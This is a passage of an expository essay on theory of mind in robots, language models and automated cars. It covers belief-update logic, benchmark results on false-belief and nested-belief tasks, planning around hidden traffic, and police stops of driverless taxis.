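The update rule works badly when someone recovers from a false belief. Suppose A comes back after the events in the table, still believing that the cube is in box 1, and watches B move it from box 2 to box 3. The published rule removes "in box 2" from A's world, where it was never true, and adds "in box 3". In the robot's model, A now believes that the cube is in boxes 1 and 3 at once. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which Alice believes that something is false, learns that it is true, and ends up believing both.

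The usual solution is to rank the possible worlds by how plausible each person finds them. A person believes what is true in all the worlds they find most plausible, and new evidence can change the ranking without ruling any world out. Dissing and Bolander left this for future work. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (2023) uses such rankings for robots that work with people.

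The robot also assumes that everybody in the room sees everything that happens there. *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents* (2023) drops this assumption. In its example, a doctor on a rescue team is busy with something else and hasn't noticed that a fire has started. A robot that represents her false belief can warn her.

A deeper assumption is that the robot is never wrong, since its model always marks one world as the actual one. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (2016) calls this the "god perspective" and says that it isn't enough for modelling agents who can be mistaken. It suits an experimenter who has set up the table himself, but a robot at the roadside needs to allow for the possibility that the driver is right and its own camera is wrong.

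### From what someone saw to what he believes

Language models have no such update rule, so researchers have tested whether they can infer what someone believes from what that person perceived in some other way. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) separates the question of whether Sally saw Anne move the marble from the question of where Sally will look, given that she didn't see it.

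One study used 600 pairs of a story and a question from an older test called ToMi, half about true beliefs and half about false ones. In the first step, eight models listed who perceived what each sentence of the story described. On average, the models were right about 78% of the sentences, and about 93% of the remarks in a second set of stories, written as conversations.

In the second step, they gave the models the correct list and asked about the characters' beliefs. Several models still did badly on false beliefs, even though the list should have made the task easy. The researchers then had a simple program delete everything the character in question hadn't perceived.

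| Model | False beliefs, given the list | False beliefs, after the deletions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 99% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38% | 99% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32% | 98% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 61% | 97% |

So the models could mostly tell who had seen what, but they didn't ignore what the character had missed. Deleting those events works like Hu and colleagues' perspective functions, but on a story instead of a list of variables. It also changes the task, because the marble never moves in the shortened story. The program has already handled the false belief, and the model only has to say where the marble is. But with this method, GPT-4o's score on *true* beliefs fell from 85% to 66%.

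All these models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones do much better on simple false beliefs. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested OpenAI models on a false-belief task designed for adults, who estimate how likely a character is to look for an object in each container. Adults who know where the object really is tend to overestimate the chance that the character will look there. GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100% to the place where the character believed the object was, whether or not it had been given the true location. GPT-4o's answers varied widely.

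### From what someone believes to what he does

Mary takes a can of Pringles off a supermarket shelf and goes to pay for it. The chips inside are mouldy. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) asks three questions about stories like this. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? If she paid for them, was that reasonable?

Researchers had language models write 3,600 two-sentence stories and kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all approved. The stories leave out words such as "see" and "notice", so a model has to infer, for example, that nobody can see through a can. A random guess has a 50% chance of being right on each question.

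| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The last column is open to doubt. Scores far below 50% mean that a model consistently gives the other answer, and "no" is a defensible answer to whether it was reasonable to buy mouldy chips. The model may be basing its answer on the facts instead of on what Mary knew. People do this too when they call a decision bad because it turned out badly. The scores in the middle column are harder to explain this way, because Mary can't report mould she doesn't know about.

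One of GPT-4o's answers shows how the mistake happens. In the story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake inside. When Gu and colleagues told the model to think step by step, it wrote that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, would keep away and call animal control. Nothing in the story gives the neighbour any reason to suspect a snake.

Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question helped a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement. It evidently could take Mary's ignorance into account, but often didn't without the reminder. GPT-4o still scored only 42% on judgement.

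GPT-5 is the newest model in these results and is more than a year old, so they don't show what today's leading models do. The general problem remained in 2026. *EnactToM* (2026), a test in which models control agents in a simulated space, found that several of them did much better on direct questions about beliefs than on tasks that depended on those beliefs. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) points out that some people with certain clinical conditions can also say what another person believes but don't use this to predict what that person will do.

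The gap doesn't show up in every task. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could bring about particular beliefs in others through planning and action rather than conversation. The published statistics imply that GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the false-belief tasks, compared with 55% for people and 36% for Claude Opus 4.1. So GPT-5, which misjudged Mary, did better than people when it had to use someone's beliefs. One possible reason is that the goal made those beliefs relevant from the start, as the reminder did for Claude.

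### When the speaker is the one who is wrong

Suppose a driver tells a police officer, "I believe the limit here is 75," when it is 60. The officer should correct him but also remember the driver's mistaken belief, because it helps explain his speed.

Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested this kind of case in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They asked 24 models 13,000 questions. In some, a speaker states a false belief and asks whether he holds it. In others, the false belief belongs to a third party such as James. The answer is "yes" in both cases, because the question states that the person holds the belief. The newer models in the study answered correctly about 95% of the time for third parties but only 62.6% for the speaker. GPT-4o scored 98.2% when the speaker's belief was true and 64.4% when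 it was false. DeepSeek-R1 dropped from over 90% to 14.4%.

The models could evidently represent a false belief, since they did so for James. They probably failed to do so for the user because developers train them to correct users' mistakes, so they addressed whether the belief was true instead of who held it. McCarthy wanted a machine to use one description for every knower, but these models treated the user differently. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are old, and developers could probably correct this with training, so the figures are poor evidence about current models.

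### Whether models just recognise the stories

The story of Sally and Anne appears in thousands of textbooks and papers, and so in the text that language models learn from. A model might therefore give the right answer by repeating the pattern of such stories. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to the stories could make GPT-3.5 answer wrongly. For example, it answered that a person looking at a transparent bag of popcorn believed the bag was full of chocolate because of its label.

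One way to check whether models only repeat remembered answers is to test them on new stories. Gu and colleagues used stories about supermarkets, second-hand sales and locked phones, and most large models still scored over 95% on questions about who was aware of what. It is therefore hard to argue that models only repeat remembered answers. But a model can also do well on a new story by using a shortcut, and many tests allow this.

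*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for shortcuts in questions such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched the cake's last move together, the answer is where it went, so this four-level question can be answered from a single event. In Hi-ToM, an earlier test, only 3 of the 120 fourth-level questions depended on four separate events. In 85% of the 120, the right answer was also the answer to a shorter version of the question, or the place where the object really was.

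They wrote 1,000 questions in which each level depends on a different event, and tested models that were current in September 2026. The table gives scores for immediate answers on all the stories, and for step-by-step answers on the half that are written as ordinary prose.

| Model | Immediate: level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4 | Step by step: level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
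| GPT-6 Sol | 92% | 62% | 33% | 94% | 58% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70% | 33% | 16% | 93% | 59% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 35% | 17% | 98% | 63% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60% | 49% | 15% | 76% | 68% | 23% |

The models' average at level 4 rose to 60.5% with extended thinking turned on. Twenty human volunteers, who couldn't reread the stories, scored 58% at level 1 and 7% at level 4. They scored 42% on level 4 questions that allowed shortcuts.

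The answer format also mattered a great deal. When You and colleagues offered seven options, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 34% to 92% overall, while GPT-6 Sol hardly changed. The 92% may overstate how well Claude Opus 5.5 can follow beliefs, because options let a model eliminate wrong answers, but the 34% clearly doesn't measure that ability.

They also looked inside two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, by preventing them from using one paragraph of the story at a time. When a model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph that settled the question made its answer over 100,000 times less probable on average, while hiding other paragraphs made little difference. So the correct answers came from the right part of the story, not from a general idea of how such stories end. Many wrong answers were correct answers to a shorter question. This was true of 75% of Gemma's mistakes at level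 4, and these answers depended on the paragraph that settled the shorter question.

This supports a weaker version of the objection. Current models do read the story, and when they reason step by step, most rarely make mistakes on questions that involve only one false belief. But high scores on older tests of nested belief are weak evidence that a model or a person can track nested beliefs.

The remedy from You and colleagues works like the robot with the cubes. A language model reads the story once and writes down each event, who saw it and who knew that they saw it. An ordinary program then works out the answers. This raised the average at level 4 to 83% with extended thinking. On 90 questions where the researchers wrote the records themselves, the program got every answer right. As with the robot, the errors came from recording the events, not from reasoning about them.

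### Traffic that a car can't see

An automated car has to allow for the possibility that it has failed to see something, as the driver who passed the BMW did. One common method is to assume that a vehicle is just outside the visible area. In 2018 Piotr Orzechowski and colleagues described a planner that works out every position such a vehicle could reach within a few seconds, given limits on its speed, and rejects any manoeuvre that could lead to a collision. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published safety rules in 2017 that also require caution where visibility is limited and let the car make reasonable assumptions about how fast hidden traffic is going.

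On the hill, a sensor on the roof, 2 metres above the road, can see an oncoming car of the earlier height from about

√(2 × 2000 × 2) + √(2 × 2000 × 1.08) ≈ 89 + 66 = 155 m.

The planner therefore assumes an oncoming car at 155 metres. Passing the BMW takes about 360 metres of clear road, so the planner stays behind it. On a flat road with a clear view for a mile, any hidden car is at least a mile away, so the planner can overtake.

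The planner includes the hypothetical car from the policeman's sentence. It assumes there may be a car only where it can't rule one out, so it also gets the flat road right, whereas changing a single fact gave the driver no credit for what he could see. None of this requires awareness of other minds, because the planner treats the hidden car only as an object with a maximum speed.

Other drivers can also reveal what is hidden. Suppose a parked van blocks an automated car's view of a crossing, but a driver in the next lane can see it. A pedestrian is there 10% of the time. The other driver brakes 90% of the time if there is one and 10% of the time if there isn't. If he brakes, the chance of a pedestrian is

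(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5.

If he doesn't, it falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81), or about 1.2%. His brake lights do the same job as the barn.

In 2018 Oladapo Afolabi and colleagues proposed inferring hidden traffic from what other drivers do, under the name "people as sensors". In 2022 Masha Itkina and colleagues trained a neural network to turn the movements of several drivers into a map of which hidden areas were likely to be occupied, and tested it on recordings of real traffic. The self-driving cars now carrying passengers may also make such inferences, since a large network trained on enough driving could learn the pattern without anyone designing it, but the companies publish too little for outsiders to check.

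These systems infer what is on the road directly from a driver's movements, without representing what he believes. That usually works, but it fails when his view is also blocked. His failure to brake is then no evidence that the crossing is empty, and treating it as evidence could kill someone. A car that uses other drivers as sensors has to work out what each of them can see, which is the easier kind of perspective taking. It would need something like the reasoning that false-belief tasks test only in rarer cases, such as when a driver starts to pull out because he hasn't noticed the car.

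### Nobody at the wheel

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a car made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They stopped it and found nobody in the driver's seat. The car belonged to Waymo, a driverless taxi service. The police said they couldn't write a ticket because their citation books had no box for "robot", so they told the company about the mistake.

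Police had made similar stops before. In April 2022, San Francisco police stopped a car belonging to Cruise, another driverless taxi company, because its headlights were off. As an officer walked away from it, the car drove across the junction and stopped again. The company said the car had moved to a safer place. In June 2024, an officer in Phoenix stopped a Waymo car that had been driving on the wrong side of the road. He spoke to an employee through the car's intercom, and the company later blamed confusing signs at roadworks.

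California had already passed a law to deal with this. Assembly Bill 1777, signed in 2024, allows police to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer from 1 July 2026. The manufacturer must forward the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The law also requires a voice link in the car so that officers can talk to a person at the company.

The person on the voice link may know very little about what happened. Waymo says that its remote staff don't drive the car but answer its questions when it is unsure what to do. If the car in San Bruno was sure that it could turn there, it had no reason to ask. A passenger might have been looking at a phone. So nobody may have been aware of the U-turn as it happened, and a charge that depends on a driver's awareness of a risk, as reckless driving does in California, would then apply to nobody.

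The officer saw only the turn and can't tell what went wrong, but the relevant information still exists, split between the car's logs and its engineers. The logs record what the sensors picked up and what the car did, and the engineers know, or can find out, how the program gets from one to the other. Using the logs, they can tell whether the cameras missed a sign, the map wrongly allowed the turn, or the planner chose the turn despite having the right information. These faults need different repairs, just as a thermostat with a wrong belief needs a different repair from one with a stuck valve.

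The company can also test an excuse that a human driver could only assert. If it claims that the car would have waited had anything been coming, its engineers can rerun the program on the recorded scene with an oncoming car added. This keeps the car's rule the same and changes the traffic, as the driver with the barn wanted the policeman to do. Waymo's researchers did something similar in 2021, when they put a simulated version of their system into reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. But the company owns the logs, the program and the simulator, and like the driver, it has an interest in the result. To check the claim, a regulator would need access to all three.
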